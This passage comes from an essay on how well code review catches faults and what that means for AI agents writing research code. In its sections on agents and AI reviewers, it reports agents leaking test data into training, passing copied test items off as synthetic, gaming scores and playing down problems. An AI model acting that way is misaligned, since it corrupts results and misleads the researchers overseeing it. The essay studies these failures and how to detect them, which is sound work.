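Both figures combine code inspection with an earlier inspection of the design, and Fagan notes that in the systems project each inspection caught less than two-thirds of the errors on its own. The figures also leave out any error that nobody noticed. Fagan was promoting the method and used IBM's own data for the systems project, but warned that IBM's results might not hold everywhere.

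### Reading compared with testing

*Comparing the Effectiveness of Software Testing Strategies* (Basili and Selby, 1985; journal version 1987) describes a controlled experiment with 32 professional programmers and 42 advanced students. The experiment used four short programs with 34 known faults in total. Each person examined three of the programs, using a different technique for each. For one, they read the code and compared what it did with its specification. For another, they ran the program on inputs chosen from the specification. For the third, they ran the program on inputs chosen to make every statement run at least once.

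Readers found 54% of the faults on average, about as many as people who tested from the specification. People using the third technique found 41%. The professionals found 16 percentage points more of the faults by reading than they averaged with the other two techniques, which implies that they found about 60% by reading. Individual results ranged from none of a program's faults to all of them. Readers found 71% of the faults in calculations but only 43% of those in control flow, where a program takes the wrong branch or skips a step.

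Across the three techniques, the professionals found 50% of the faults but thought they had found 75%. Code readers judged their own performance best, in that those who thought they had found more faults usually had. A reviewer's confidence may therefore help a team decide which program needs a second look, but it is a poor guide to how many faults remain.

People who ran the programs overlooked about 30% of the faults visible in the output. A checker who looks through logs and plots could easily miss visible faults in the same way.

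### What reviewers comment on at work

Most organizations now use a much lighter kind of review. The author submits a change through a tool, and one or more colleagues read it when they have time and leave comments, usually without meeting. A column in Communications of the ACM reported that several studies had found inspection meetings unnecessary, or probably so, and that the meetings delayed projects by two weeks on average.

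Much of what reviewers find doesn't affect what the program does. In *What Types of Defects Are Really Discovered in Code Reviews?*, Mäntylä and Lassenius (2009) examined nine reviews at a software company and 23 by students, which together found over 750 problems. After removing false alarms, they classified 77% of the problems found at the company and 85% of those found by students as maintainability issues. These make code harder to read or change, and include unclear names, missing comments and duplicated code. The programmers had already tested the code, which would have removed some functional faults. *Modern Code Reviews in Open-source Projects* reports almost the same proportion of maintainability issues, 75%, among more than 1,400 changes made during review.

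In *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges Of Modern Code Review*, Bacchelli and Bird (2013) report that 44% of the 873 programmers and testers they surveyed at Microsoft gave finding defects as their main reason for reviewing code. But only 14% of the 570 review comments they classified concerned defects, while 29% suggested improvements such as removing unused code. In *Code Reviews Do Not Find Bugs*, which also uses Microsoft data, Czerwonka, Greiler and Tilford (2015) report that about 15% of comments point to a possible defect and at least half concern maintainability.

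The title of Czerwonka and colleagues' paper claims more than these percentages can show. Suppose a reviewer leaves 20 comments and three identify real faults. That is 15% of the comments, but if the program had four faults, the reviewer caught 75% of them. If it had 30, the reviewer caught 10%. *The End of Code Review* (2026), which argues that coding agents supersede human inspection, cites Czerwonka and colleagues for the conclusion that reviews don't catch deep errors of logic, which their published percentages can't establish.

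Bacchelli and Bird found that 65 of 78 review comments about defects concerned logic, but most of those dealt with simple slips, such as a special case that the programmer forgot. Only six dealt with high-level problems. Some interviewees complained that their colleagues looked only for easy errors. The main difficulty in reviewing was understanding what a change was for, and programmers said that finding defects took more understanding than anything else they did in a review.

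### Experiments with planted faults

Planted faults measure detection directly, at least for the faults that the researchers chose. In *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?* (2021), 146 people, mostly working developers, reviewed a short change. It contained an ordinary bug in how the program handled an unusual case, and 52% found it. Each reviewer's change also contained one of two security faults, both caused by a failure to check input. One was SQL injection, a well-known weakness that lets an attacker slip commands to a database through an input field. The other was a quantity that the program accepted without checking that it made sense. Reviewers were far more likely to recognize the SQL injection.

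In *Less is More*, Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022) tested whether 150 people would notice two other security faults. The program protected passwords with an outdated method and revealed private data in an error message. One group received no special instructions, and another was asked to look for security problems.

| Planted fault | Found without a prompt | Found with a prompt |
|---|---|---|
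| SQL injection | 65% | 81% |
| Unchecked quantity | 21% | 32% |
| Outdated password protection | 21% | 61% |
| Private data in an error message | 3% | 46% |

In the 2021 experiment, people who missed the fault were told that the code contained a vulnerability and looked again, so the right-hand column includes both attempts. Braz and colleagues instead compared separate groups. In both experiments, knowing what kind of problem to look for let many people find a fault they would otherwise have missed. Some of those who missed the faults said they had been concentrating on the code's structure.

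That is encouraging for experiment plans. A checker who knows that the plan allows excluding only crashed or badly trained runs has good reason to examine every line that drops a run. But the plan doesn't help the checker find a fault that nobody thought to mention. Even after being warned that the code contained a vulnerability, two-thirds of the reviewers never found the unchecked quantity.

### What changes the detection rate

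Reviewers seem to do better on small changes. Czerwonka and colleagues found that the share of useful comments falls as a change covers more files, and that the drop becomes noticeable at about 20 files. *An Insight into Security Code Review with LLMs* (2024) summarizes a study of Google's Chromium OS, which compared 516 reviews that caught a security defect with 374 that missed one. Reviews were more likely to miss the defect when the change touched more directories. One likely reason, according to research summarized in *Does Order Matter?* (2026), is that following a large change often takes more working memory than people have, especially when the parts of a bug lie in different places.

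Longer reviews caught more in the Chromium OS data, but this may be because careful reviewers take longer. The blog Entropic Thoughts repeats a popular rule from the 2010 book *Making Software* that a reviewer finds about one defect every ten minutes during the first hour of the day's reviewing, at up to about 50 lines per ten minutes. That reading speed is twice Fagan's for inspection meetings. The rule doesn't give a detection rate, because nobody knows how many defects remain. Advice of this kind calls for caution, because some of it comes from companies that sell review tools. Jason Cohen's *Best Kept Secrets of Peer Code Review* (2006), for example, came from SmartBear Software, according to an O'Reilly bibliography.

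Familiarity with the code helps a lot. At Microsoft, code authors found 33% of comments useful when the reviewer had never seen that part of the code before, and 67% by the reviewer's third time. A useful comment doesn't necessarily point out a defect, but programmers told Bacchelli and Bird that reviewers who know the code also find subtler problems.

The evidence on checklists is mixed. Fagan recommended them, and some later experiments with students found that they helped, while others found no difference. Braz and colleagues told two further groups to look for security problems and also gave them a security checklist. One group's checklist was short and tailored to the faults in the code. Neither group did significantly better than people who received only the instruction.

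Giving reviewers a list of suspected problems can narrow their search. In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024) had 29 experienced programmers review small programs with planted problems, most of which concerned maintainability. Without AI help, they found a median of 50% of the problems. The median was also 50% in reviews that started from a GPT-4 draft, even though the draft already named 42% of the problems on average. In those reviews, the programmers looked mainly at the code that the draft flagged. Today's models would write a better draft, but reviewers might still search the rest of the code less.

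In a third set of reviews, the programmers received a draft that listed every planted problem. They kept nearly all of its comments but saved no time, because they still had to check each one against the code. Tufano and colleagues recommend that people review the code themselves before they see an automated review.

Adding reviewers helps, but each one adds less than the last. If each reviewer has a 50% chance of finding any given fault, two working independently should find 75% of the faults on average, and three should find 88%. The gain is smaller when some faults are harder to see than others. Suppose a program has 20 faults, and each reviewer has an 80% chance of finding any of the ten easy ones and a 20% chance of finding any of the ten hard ones. One reviewer still finds half on average, but two find only 66% and three find 74%. The first two reviewers have already found most of the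 faults that the third one finds.

### Estimating how many faults remain

Capture-recapture is a method that uses the overlap between two reviewers' lists of faults to estimate how many both missed. Biologists count animals in much the same way, by marking those they catch and seeing how many marked ones turn up in a second catch.

Suppose one reviewer finds 12 faults and another finds 10, with 6 in common. The second reviewer found 6 of the first reviewer's 12, which suggests that this reviewer catches about half of all faults. If 10 faults are about half, the program has about 20. In general,

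total faults ≈ (found by first × found by second) / found by both.

The estimated total here is 12 × 10 / 6 = 20 faults. Together the reviewers found 12 + 10 − 6 = 16 different faults, so about four remain undetected.

The estimate is rough because the numbers are so small. If the lists had shared five faults, the estimated total would have been 24, with seven still to find. If they had shared seven, it would have been about 17, with two still to find. *Predicting Defect Content and Quality Assurance Effectiveness by Combining Expert Judgment* (2014) gives four inspectors as the minimum for suitable estimates.

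The formula also assumes that the reviewers find faults independently, so the second reviewer is no more likely to find a fault because the first one did. This assumption fails when some faults are easier to see, because both reviewers tend to find those. In the example with ten easy and ten hard faults, each reviewer finds 10 on average, and they have 6.8 in common, so the formula gives a total of 14.7. Together they have found 13.2 different faults, which implies that only 1.5 remain, when the true number is 6.8.

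Reviewers who talk to each other first, or who start from the same automated draft, will also list too many of the same defects, and the estimate of the total will be too low. If one reviewer concentrates on the data and the other on the statistics, their lists may barely overlap, and the estimate will be too high.

More elaborate versions of the method can allow for some of this. *Effective Automated Decision Support for Managing Crowdtesting* (2018) describes four, which differ in whether they let faults vary in difficulty and people vary in ability. Differences in ability alone don't bias the simple formula, but differences in difficulty do, and correcting for those takes more than two reviewers. Even then, a fault that no reviewer could recognize doesn't affect the overlap, so the estimate should be treated as a minimum unless the reviewers had very different specialties.

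### What detection rate should a team expect?

One attentive reviewer will probably catch between 40% and 65% of the ordinary functional faults in a short program. This range is a judgment based on a few experiments, whose averages mostly fall between 50% and 65%. A slow, formal inspection by a trained team may do better. The rate can be 20% or lower for an unfamiliar kind of fault that the reviewer isn't looking for. Everyday review of large changes is probably worse than the experiments suggest, but the studies of it mostly count comments, so they can't show whether this is true.

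The hour set aside for checking code in the flattery study now looks optimistic, because at the speed of Fagan's meetings, reviewers would cover 150 lines in that time. Reviewers also miss about half of the defects, which limits how many a team can tolerate in delegated work. In the earlier example of a 12-run sweep, delegation stopped saving time once it added an undetected bug to about 16% of sweeps. If review catches half of the bugs an agent adds, delegation would stop saving time once the agent added a bug to about a third of its sweeps.

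Most of the reviewer's comments will probably be about readability and structure. Such comments can be valuable in software that people maintain for years. Mäntylä and Lassenius cite an experiment in which programmers took 28% longer to add features to a badly structured program than to a well-structured one that did the same things. But a research team may run a script for one sweep and never open it again. Clearer variable names then matter much less than whether the script loaded the right 12 models.

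## Can reviewers catch the errors in research code written by AI?

If an online shop charges the wrong tax, a customer eventually complains, but research code has no customers to report its errors. If the script for the flattery study scores the answers incorrectly, it still prints a percentage. Nobody knows beforehand how often the trained copies will lie, so 8% looks no more suspicious than 14%. An error may even make the result more interesting, which gives the researchers less reason to look for it.

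In *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2023) point out that engineers can try a model on a small scale in a real product, whereas scientists usually have nothing to deploy. Engineers also often need only a rough idea of a model's performance, while scientists' claims can depend on a difference of a few points.

### One wrong line in the flattery study

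Suppose the agent takes its training prompts and the 300 role-play test questions from one long list. It should pick the test questions from what remains after choosing the training prompts, but one line of code picks them from the full list. Some test questions then also appear in the training data, each with a truthful reply, and the copies learn to repeat those replies. Researchers call this data leakage, and it means the test no longer measures how the model behaves on new questions.

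The figures below are invented for a case where a copy never lies on a question it saw in training and copies in the same group get similar scores. The last column shows the result of applying the plan's rule that the averages must differ by at least 5 points.

| What is true, and what went wrong | No flattery | All flattery | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flattery increases lying; no overlap | 6% | 14% | Supported |
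| Flattery increases lying; every copy saw 120 of the 300 test questions | 3.6% | 8.4% | No clear effect |
| Flattery makes no difference; no overlap | 12% | 12% | No clear effect |
| Flattery makes no difference; only the no-flattery copies saw 150 test questions | 6% | 12% | Supported |

The same kind of mistake can hide a real effect or create a false one. A checker who reads 60 training conversations will find nothing wrong with any of them. The scoring script works, and the logs show 12 normal runs.

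Real leaks can be about as damaging. *Chasing Shadows* (2025) reports an experiment that added test items to the training data of models that detect security flaws in code. Adding a fifth of the test items raised the models' F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1, by 0.08 to 0.11, and the score kept rising almost in proportion to the number of items added.

A program can find exact overlaps between training and test data in seconds. *From Risk Classification to Action Plan Remediation* (2026) describes a search of a safety model's training data for runs of words that also appeared in its test items. Short runs matched because ordinary phrases recur, but no run of ten or more words did. A search like this would catch the mistake in the flattery study, but it would miss a test question that the agent had reworded.

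### Leakage in published science

Kapoor and Narayanan collected 22 papers that documented errors in machine-learning research across 17 fields. All 22 found leakage, which affected 294 published studies in total. Some studies had the same items in their training and test data. Others gave the model information it wouldn't have in real use. One predicted high blood pressure partly from whether the patient took drugs for high blood pressure. By May 2024, the running list on Princeton's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* had grown to 648 studies in 30 fields.

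These counts don't measure how common leakage is, because Kapoor and Narayanan looked for papers that had found problems. But most of the earlier reviewers read only the published studies, not the code, so they probably missed some cases.

Kapoor and Narayanan also examined research on predicting civil wars. Four papers in top political science journals claimed that complex machine-learning models clearly outperformed logistic regression, a much older statistical method. All four had leakage. In one, the researchers had filled in missing data using the training and test sets together. In another, the model's inputs included stand-ins for the outcome it was supposed to predict. After Kapoor and Narayanan corrected the errors, the complex models did not perform substantially better than logistic regression. Reviewers could not have caught these errors without the code and data.

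### What goes wrong when agents write the code

AI agents leak test data too, and not always by accident. *Open-Endedness Bench* (Shi, Ji and colleagues, 2026) reports that auditors ruled on 90 runs of PostTrainBench, where agents train other models, and found that in 11 of them the agent had put test items into the training data or used a forbidden model. This happened in 8 of 14 runs on a test of calling software functions but in none of 15 on competition mathematics. *PostTrainBench* reports that some agents copied test questions into their data scripts and presented them as synthetic examples. Another agent looked up which test items its model had failed and wrote new training data aimed at those failures, which a search for matching text might not catch.

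Other faults come from misunderstanding the task. In *Confident and Wrong*, Mehta (2026) had four models try to fix 50 bugs in well-known Python projects, five times each. GPT-5 submitted a fix every time, but only 44% of its fixes passed the projects' tests. For 19 of the bugs, all five of its fixes failed, and they closely resembled each other because the model had misread the problem in the same way each time. The best current models are much stronger, so these rates are out of date. But an agent can repeat the same mistake on every run, so getting the same answer five times doesn't confirm that it is right.

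Agents can also copy mistakes from their sources. *Bridging the Gap on AI-Assisted Scientific Software Development Through Transparency and Traceability* (2026) describes agents that wrote scientific software from published descriptions. They tended to reproduce errors in the descriptions, and the resulting code was valid and looked plausible.

Sometimes the code doesn't match the write-up. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) compares papers by three agents with the work behind them. Claude Code departed from its plan or its paper in 18% of cases, Codex in 21% and Kimi Code in 33%, for example by planning a comparison and never running it. All three agents scored lower when the review covered their code and results as well as the paper.

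### Do people still read the code?

Some researchers have largely stopped reading raw code. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) quotes Daniel Selsam of OpenAI as saying, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". The paper also analyzes open-source AI projects from 224 organizations. Between early 2024 and mid-2026, the amount of code that regular contributors submitted rose by a median of 183%, while human reviewers' comments per thousand lines fell by roughly half.

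Comments on changes with no detected AI use fell almost as much, perhaps because much AI use leaves no trace. People still formally reviewed about 80% of those changes, the same share as before. So reviewers have probably spread their attention over more code rather than stopped reviewing. *On Autopilot?* (2026), another study of open-source projects, found that most changes people made with AI closed without explicit review. Contributors who didn't own the code got these changes approved faster, and with less scrutiny, than core members did.

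The most detailed record is *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), which followed 802 developers at a software company. In June 2025, the company's technology chief told its engineers to double their output with AI. Ten months later, the number of code changes per developer had nearly doubled, and the share of changes that were later reverted (undone) had not risen.

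Over the same period, human review became much thinner:

| Share of code changes with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Any review by a person | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment in a person's review | 39% | 21% |
| A review by AI | 19% | 84% |

AI-written changes got about 9% more human comments than comparable changes and took about 20% longer to go from first review to approval, so reviewers weren't simply approving them. He et al. treat the stable share of reverted changes only as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, not as evidence that the skipped reviews had been catching little.

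People can revert a faulty change only if they notice the problem. Nobody would revert the faulty line in the flattery study, because the program runs and the result looks reasonable. A research script may also run only once, which leaves few later chances to notice an error. Even at the company, where the share of changes reverted was stable, reverts per developer rose about 1.4-fold while total changes rose 1.8-fold.

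### How many claimed improvements are real?

An agent can also misjudge the output of code that works. Shi and colleagues studied the logs of 119 runs in which agents worked on open-ended research tasks. For two groups of tasks, the logs included the actual experimental results, so the researchers could compare them with the agents' verdicts. In a contest to train a small language model faster, 16% of the agents' claimed improvements were real, and in chip design, 29% were.

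Shi and colleagues counted an improvement as real only if its logged result beat the best one so far in the same run. This standard is strict. If an agent correctly writes that its seventh variant beats the original, but its third was better still, the claim counts as false. The standard is also noisy, because rerunning an unchanged program in the training contest usually altered the result more than a new idea did. Some of the improvements counted as real were therefore probably luck, and some good ideas probably had an unlucky run. The figures come from 460 experiments in 16 runs. They don't show that agents made up the improvements that failed the standard, or that their code was faulty.

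An agent's verdict on whether a result is an improvement is weak evidence. In chip design, 29% of the results that agents called improvements were real improvements, compared with 31% of the results on which they gave no verdict. Their verdicts were more informative in the training contest, where only 1% of the results they dismissed were improvements. But 60% of the follow-up experiments in that contest built on a supposed improvement that wasn't real. Running the unchanged program a few times first would have shown how large a difference had to be to exceed chance variation.

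### Could people read it all?

Fagan suggested a speed of 150 lines an hour for inspection meetings. In He and colleagues' data, the number of changes per reviewer doubled, and the median AI-written change had 66 lines, compared with 41 for other changes. At Fagan's speed, someone who used to review ten typical changes a week needed 10 × 41 / 150 = 2.7 hours. With twice as many changes, nearly all of them AI-written, the same person would need 20 × 66 / 150 = 8.8 hours.

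Researchers who run many agents have even more code to review. In October, OpenAI's agents did an average of 5.7 workdays' worth of work per researcher per day. If each agent workday produced 500 lines of code, an invented figure, each researcher would have 2,850 new lines to read every day. At 150 lines an hour, that would take 19 hours, and two hours of reading would cover about a tenth of it.

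A lot of this code never affects a reported result, so nobody needs to read it. In the flattery study, a reviewer with limited time should start with the lines that choose the test questions, load the models, drop runs and count falsehoods. Other checks can cover some of the rest.

### Checks that don't require reading every line

The simplest check is to run the program on a case with a known answer. A copy trained to lie on every question should score close to 100%, and the original model, asked neutrally, should score close to zero. This would expose a broken scoring script, but not a problem in the training data, such as the overlapping test questions. It can also easily miss a rare fault. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026), AI agents wrote 69 versions of a missile-defense program, and 48 passed 200 known cases. Those 48 failed an average of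 387 each out of a million further cases. A program with that failure rate has about a 93% chance of passing 200 random cases.

Shuffling labels tests whether a program finds patterns in data that should have none. Shi and colleagues used this test when they measured how much agents' working habits depended on the model. For one habit, the choice of model appeared to explain 51% of the variation, but shuffled model names still explained 35%.

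In the flattery study, the team could randomly relabel the finished copies as "flattery" or "no flattery" and repeat the analysis. If large differences kept appearing, the analysis itself would be producing them. But this would not reveal that only the no-flattery copies had seen test questions. To detect that, the team would need to train new copies, giving both groups the same random mix of flattering and plain replies but leaving each group's prompts unchanged. If one group then lied more often than the other, something other than flattery would be causing the difference. Even retraining would miss an overlap with the test questions that affected every copy equally.

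Planting faults in code is a way to estimate what share of faults a reviewer catches. Suppose a colleague adds ten faults to a copy of the code and the reviewer finds six. The reviewer's detection rate is about 60%, although with only ten faults it could plausibly be anywhere from 26% to 88%. If the reviewer also found three real faults, the code probably had about five, so about two remain. The estimate will be too optimistic if the planted faults are easier to see than the real ones, and the test can't include kinds of fault that the colleague hasn't thought of. Bodkin and colleagues discuss a related proposal to test whether a company's oversight would catch an AI system that tried to sabotage its research.

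Bodkin and colleagues propose testing whether researchers understand the work. Independent auditors would pick an experiment and ask the people responsible to explain its design, code and results without help from AI. If they couldn't, any release that depended on the experiment would have to wait. The audit might reveal that nobody on the team knew where the test questions came from, but it wouldn't help if everyone confidently gave the same wrong explanation.

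Reading an agent's notes takes little time and sometimes reveals problems. *Infinity Machine* (2026) describes a self-improving research agent whose operator found four incidents in which agents gamed their scores. In two of them, the agents' own reports had already mentioned the trick. Agents also reported faults in the operator's code, including a checking program that crashed because its placeholders were unfilled. But notes include only what the agent noticed and chose to write down.

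### Writing the program twice

A team can also have a second agent write the scoring script from the plan, without seeing the first version, and then compare the figures the two scripts produce. This works best if the scripts don't share mistakes.

The classic test of whether separately written programs fail independently is Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Working separately, 27 students at two universities wrote the same anti-missile program. Every version passed 200 known cases, and most were very reliable on a million more. But the versions tended to fail on the same cases, and on some cases eight failed at once. Two or more versions failed together on 1,255 cases. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) calculates that independent failures would have produced about 127 such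 cases.

Ron and colleagues used the same specification for their agents and found the same problem. Two or more programs failed together on 429 cases, compared with about 115 expected by chance. Many of these failures involved difficult or ambiguous parts of the specification. Grouping the programs in threes and taking the majority answer still reduced average failures from 387 to 131 per million, and 68% of the groups never failed.

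In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) found a smaller benefit with twelve models and 224 programming problems. A majority vote among five versions raised the share of fully correct answers from 88% to 91%. That was less than half the gain possible if the versions had failed independently. When all the versions came from the same model, voting achieved less than 30% of the possible gain. A team should therefore get its second version from a different company's model.

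Researchers can benefit even without a majority. If two scoring scripts give different figures for the same copy, at least one is wrong, and somebody can investigate. But if the plan is unclear about refusals, both scripts may count them as falsehoods. If both use the same overlapping test questions, they will also agree on a wrong result.

### AI reviewers

An AI reviewer can read all the code, unlike a person with two free hours. For the flattery study, it could also check all 5,000 training conversations for reworded versions of the 300 test questions, which neither a text search nor a sample of 60 would reliably find.

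Shi and colleagues provide some of the best evidence on how well this works. They had an AI judge read the logs of PostTrainBench runs without seeing the auditors' rulings, and it flagged 10 of the 11 runs that the auditors had ruled to be cheating. It also flagged 13 runs that the auditors had not ruled to be cheating. Some of those 13 warnings may have been fair, because the judge also looked for practices that the auditors' rulings didn't cover, such as keeping the luckiest of several reruns.

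This success rate may not carry over to honest mistakes. Cheating often breaks a written rule that the judge can quote, but a misunderstanding of the task may look reasonable to another model. In Mehta's tests, all four models failed on eight of the 50 bugs. AI reviewers may also find fault with code that works. When Mehta gave the models bug reports for code that somebody had already fixed, they changed the correct code in 60–90% of runs.

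AI reviewers also need a complete record of the work. Ding and colleagues examined 24 automated research systems and found that 83% had public code, but only 38% had released the random seeds or execution logs needed to reproduce a run. Shi and colleagues' judge missed only one cheating run, which had used a data script that did not appear in the log.

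## Can research judgment survive without hands-on experimental work?

Researchers need to know how experiments go wrong in order to approve a plan, choose which lines of code to read and notice odd results. Most of today's alignment researchers learned this by running experiments. If agents take over that work, experienced researchers may slowly lose the knowledge, and newcomers may never gain it. These are separate worries, because someone with ten years of practice may be able to judge experiments they didn't run, even if nobody could learn to do so without first running their own.

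### People who direct work they don't do

Science already separates judgment from execution to some extent. The head of a large laboratory may not have run an experiment in years, but still chooses the questions and decides which results to believe. Theoretical physicists interpret measurements they couldn't make. Sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans use the term "interactional expertise" for the knowledge of someone who can't do the work themselves but has talked with practitioners long enough to discuss it fluently and ask good questions. Peer review partly depends on this, since reviewers often come from a neighboring specialty.

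Most heads of laboratories spent years doing experiments before they ran a lab, so they are weak evidence that newcomers can develop research judgment without hands-on work. They also have students who can tell them that a result appeared only on the fourth attempt. An AI agent could report this too, but Greenblatt has observed that AI models often play down problems, which suggests that a supervisor can't count on it. Theorists do hands-on work too, in the form of calculations, and they usually rely on experimenters to judge whether a measurement is sound.

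A better argument for separating research judgment from hands-on work is that delegation lets people see more results. Suppose a researcher can either run 12 small studies a year by hand or read 150 run by agents, writing down a prediction before opening each one. Reading the 150 gives the researcher far more practice at predicting results. But if 15 of them contain silent errors, some of what the researcher learns will be false.

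### Knowledge that nobody writes down

The case against separating research judgment from hands-on experimental work starts with tacit knowledge, which is what people know how to do but can't fully explain. The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi summed it up as "we can know more than we can tell".

*The TEA Set* (Collins, 1974) studied seven British laboratories that had built or were building a new kind of gas laser, which a Canadian defense laboratory had announced in 1970. Nobody Collins spoke to had built one from written sources alone, although several had tried. Laboratories succeeded after visiting or phoning a group with a working laser, or after someone moved from one laboratory to the other. Even then, early attempts often failed, because the groups with working lasers didn't know which details mattered. One British laboratory gave up on machining electrodes to the precise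 shape its source had specified, while an American laboratory used lengths of aluminum banister rail.

Collins gives another example in Physics Today's *Q&A* (2021). People who built a laser from a circuit diagram naturally put the heavy capacitor on the bench, which made the wire to the upper electrode too long for the laser to work. Visitors to a successful laboratory had seen the metal frame that held the capacitor close to the electrode. According to Collins's *Tacit Knowledge, Trust, and the Q of Sapphire* (2000), Western scientists took about twenty years to repeat a Russian measurement on sapphire, partly because they lacked such tacit knowledge.

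AI research has an advantage here because researchers can copy code exactly. A complete set of code and data includes details like the short wire, even if nobody knows they matter. Papers leave more out, which may be one reason agents in RECLAIM did worst when they had to write the code from the paper.

Copying doesn't help much when an experiment is new or someone has to work out why it failed. Collins describes a member of the Canadian laboratory who saw that another group's laser depended on a property of its transformer that people then thought insignificant. By his own account, only previous experience let him see this.

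People building a laser could at least tell when it worked, because its beam could make the laboratory wall smoke. Collins also studied early detectors of gravitational waves, where physicists disagreed about whether a working detector should be detecting anything. The flattery study is more like the detectors, because no percentage of false statements would prove that the experiment had worked. The researchers therefore have to rely partly on their sense of how such experiments usually go.

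People also notice unexpected things while fixing equipment. One of Collins's interviewees described adding wires near a laser's electrodes to make the electric field less even. The discharge improved, but not for the reason the team expected, and this led to a new type of laser. Similarly, someone debugging the flattery study's scoring script might notice that the all-flattery copies had become bolder salespeople even when they told the truth. An agent might fix the script without mentioning the change in the copies. One example doesn't show how often discoveries start this way, but a researcher who sees only the final percentages can't notice that change.

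### When does experience lead to good judgment?

Years of practice don't always improve judgment. Kahneman had studied errors in expert judgment, and Klein had studied experts whose intuition worked well. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009), they agreed that intuition deserves trust only if the environment is predictable enough and the person has had a chance to learn its regularities, which usually takes a lot of practice with prompt feedback. How confident the person feels is not a reliable guide to whether their intuition is right.

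Experienced fire commanders usually thought of a single plan, imagined how it would play out and adjusted it if they saw a problem. By contrast, when Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army, he felt certain he knew how each would perform. Statistics from the training school showed that the assessments had almost no predictive value, but he still felt certain.

Running experiments is a good way to learn some kinds of judgment. A researcher who suspects that a faulty data file caused a crash can find out within minutes, but one who decides that a lower deception score reflects real honesty may never learn whether that was right. Hands-on work therefore teaches people to find faults much better than it teaches them to choose proxies, so delegating it puts fault-finding at greater risk. But practice at finding faults can also help with choosing proxies. A researcher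 is more likely to suspect that role-play explains the flattery result after reading hundreds of odd replies while trying to get an experiment to work.

Kahneman and Klein also describe a way to pass on some tacit knowledge. Nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit could recognize dangerous infections before blood tests came back positive, but they couldn't say how. Researchers asked them about specific cases and identified the signs they used, some of which had not yet appeared in the medical literature. After confirming the findings with nurses at another hospital, the researchers created a training program for new nurses. Someone could interview alignment researchers in the same way about results they distrusted and later found to be wrong. This method would be harder to use for judgments about proxies, because there is no equivalent of a blood test to show who was right.

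### Rating ideas before and after someone tries them

Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, tested how well experts can judge a research idea before anyone carries it out. They randomly assigned 43 researchers one idea each for improving how people prompt language models. Experts had written 19 of the ideas, and an AI agent based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet the other 24. The researchers could change experimental details but not the main method. They spent an average of 103 hours each on their projects and wrote short papers. Then 58 expert reviewers, who didn't know where the ideas came from, scored the papers and code. Reviewers in an earlier study had already scored the ideas alone.

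| Average score out of 10 | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.9 | 4.9 | 5.8 | 4.7 |
| Excitement | 4.4 | 4.5 | 5.7 | 3.9 |
| Effectiveness | 4.8 | 4.8 | 6.0 | 4.1 |
| Overall | 4.6 | 4.0 | 5.4 | 3.4 |

The AI ideas' scores fell significantly more than the human ideas' scores on all four measures. Their final averages were lower, but with only 43 ideas that difference could be due to chance. The AI model is also long out of date.

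For the division of labor, the more important result is that reviewers' overall scores before and after execution were only weakly related. The correlation was 0.16 for human ideas and −0.09 for AI ideas, where 1 would be a perfect linear relationship and 0 none. These figures are imprecise. With 19 human ideas, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.3 to 0.6, and reviewers' scores vary with taste. Still, the people who rated the ideas were experienced researchers, and their experience didn't make them good at predicting how the projects would turn out.

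Once they had results, reviewers pointed out missing comparisons, poor measures and high computing costs, which the earlier reviews had almost entirely overlooked. They spent an average of 52.5 minutes on each review and hadn't run any of the experiments. This favors separating judgment from execution, provided the judgment comes after the results. When agents can run small experiments cheaply, a researcher can have them try ten ideas before choosing one.

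But the later scores are opinions too, and Si and colleagues didn't plant errors to see whether reviewers would find them. Some problems emerged only when someone tried to do the work. For instance, one AI-generated idea required data that didn't exist, and the person carrying it out had to drop that part. The reviewers also had research experience, so the study can't show whether someone without it could have judged the results.

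### Do experienced people lose their skills?

The most direct evidence of experts losing skill after using AI comes from colonoscopy, where software can mark suspicious growths on the video during the examination. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues of 19 experienced endoscopists at four centers in Poland. The study compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the centers introduced the software with those done without AI in the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of 795 examinations before and 22.4% of 648 after.

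The study was not randomized, so a change in the patients or the season could explain some of the drop. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), a later trial in Norway, found no such loss. Thirteen doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The six experienced doctors found polyps of at least 5 millimeters in 28.3% of examinations before using AI and 27.2% afterward. The seven less experienced doctors improved from 31.9% to 39.5% while they had the software, but after adjusting for differences between patients, the trial found no lasting gain or loss.

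When their skills were measured, the Polish doctors were still using AI for other patients, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may disappear once people work without the software. The Norwegian trial also had too few doctors and examinations to rule out a modest decline.

Researchers who use agents every day are more like the Polish doctors. Spotting a growth on a screen is a fast visual skill, though, while judging an experiment is slower and draws on broader knowledge, so that ability may not fade in the same way. But the doctors still performed every examination, whereas a researcher may stop writing experiment code altogether. That could cause a larger loss over several years than either study could detect.

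For now, experienced researchers can probably judge a lot of work they didn't do, at least when it resembles experiments they once ran. Their knowledge will become less useful as methods change. A researcher who learned to spot faults in 2024 training code may not recognize the faults in a system that AI agents designed in 2028.

### Can newcomers learn without doing the work?

Newcomers have less experience to rely on. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) describes a randomized experiment with 52 programmers who had to learn Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once. They had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks, and half could use a chat assistant that could write the full solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

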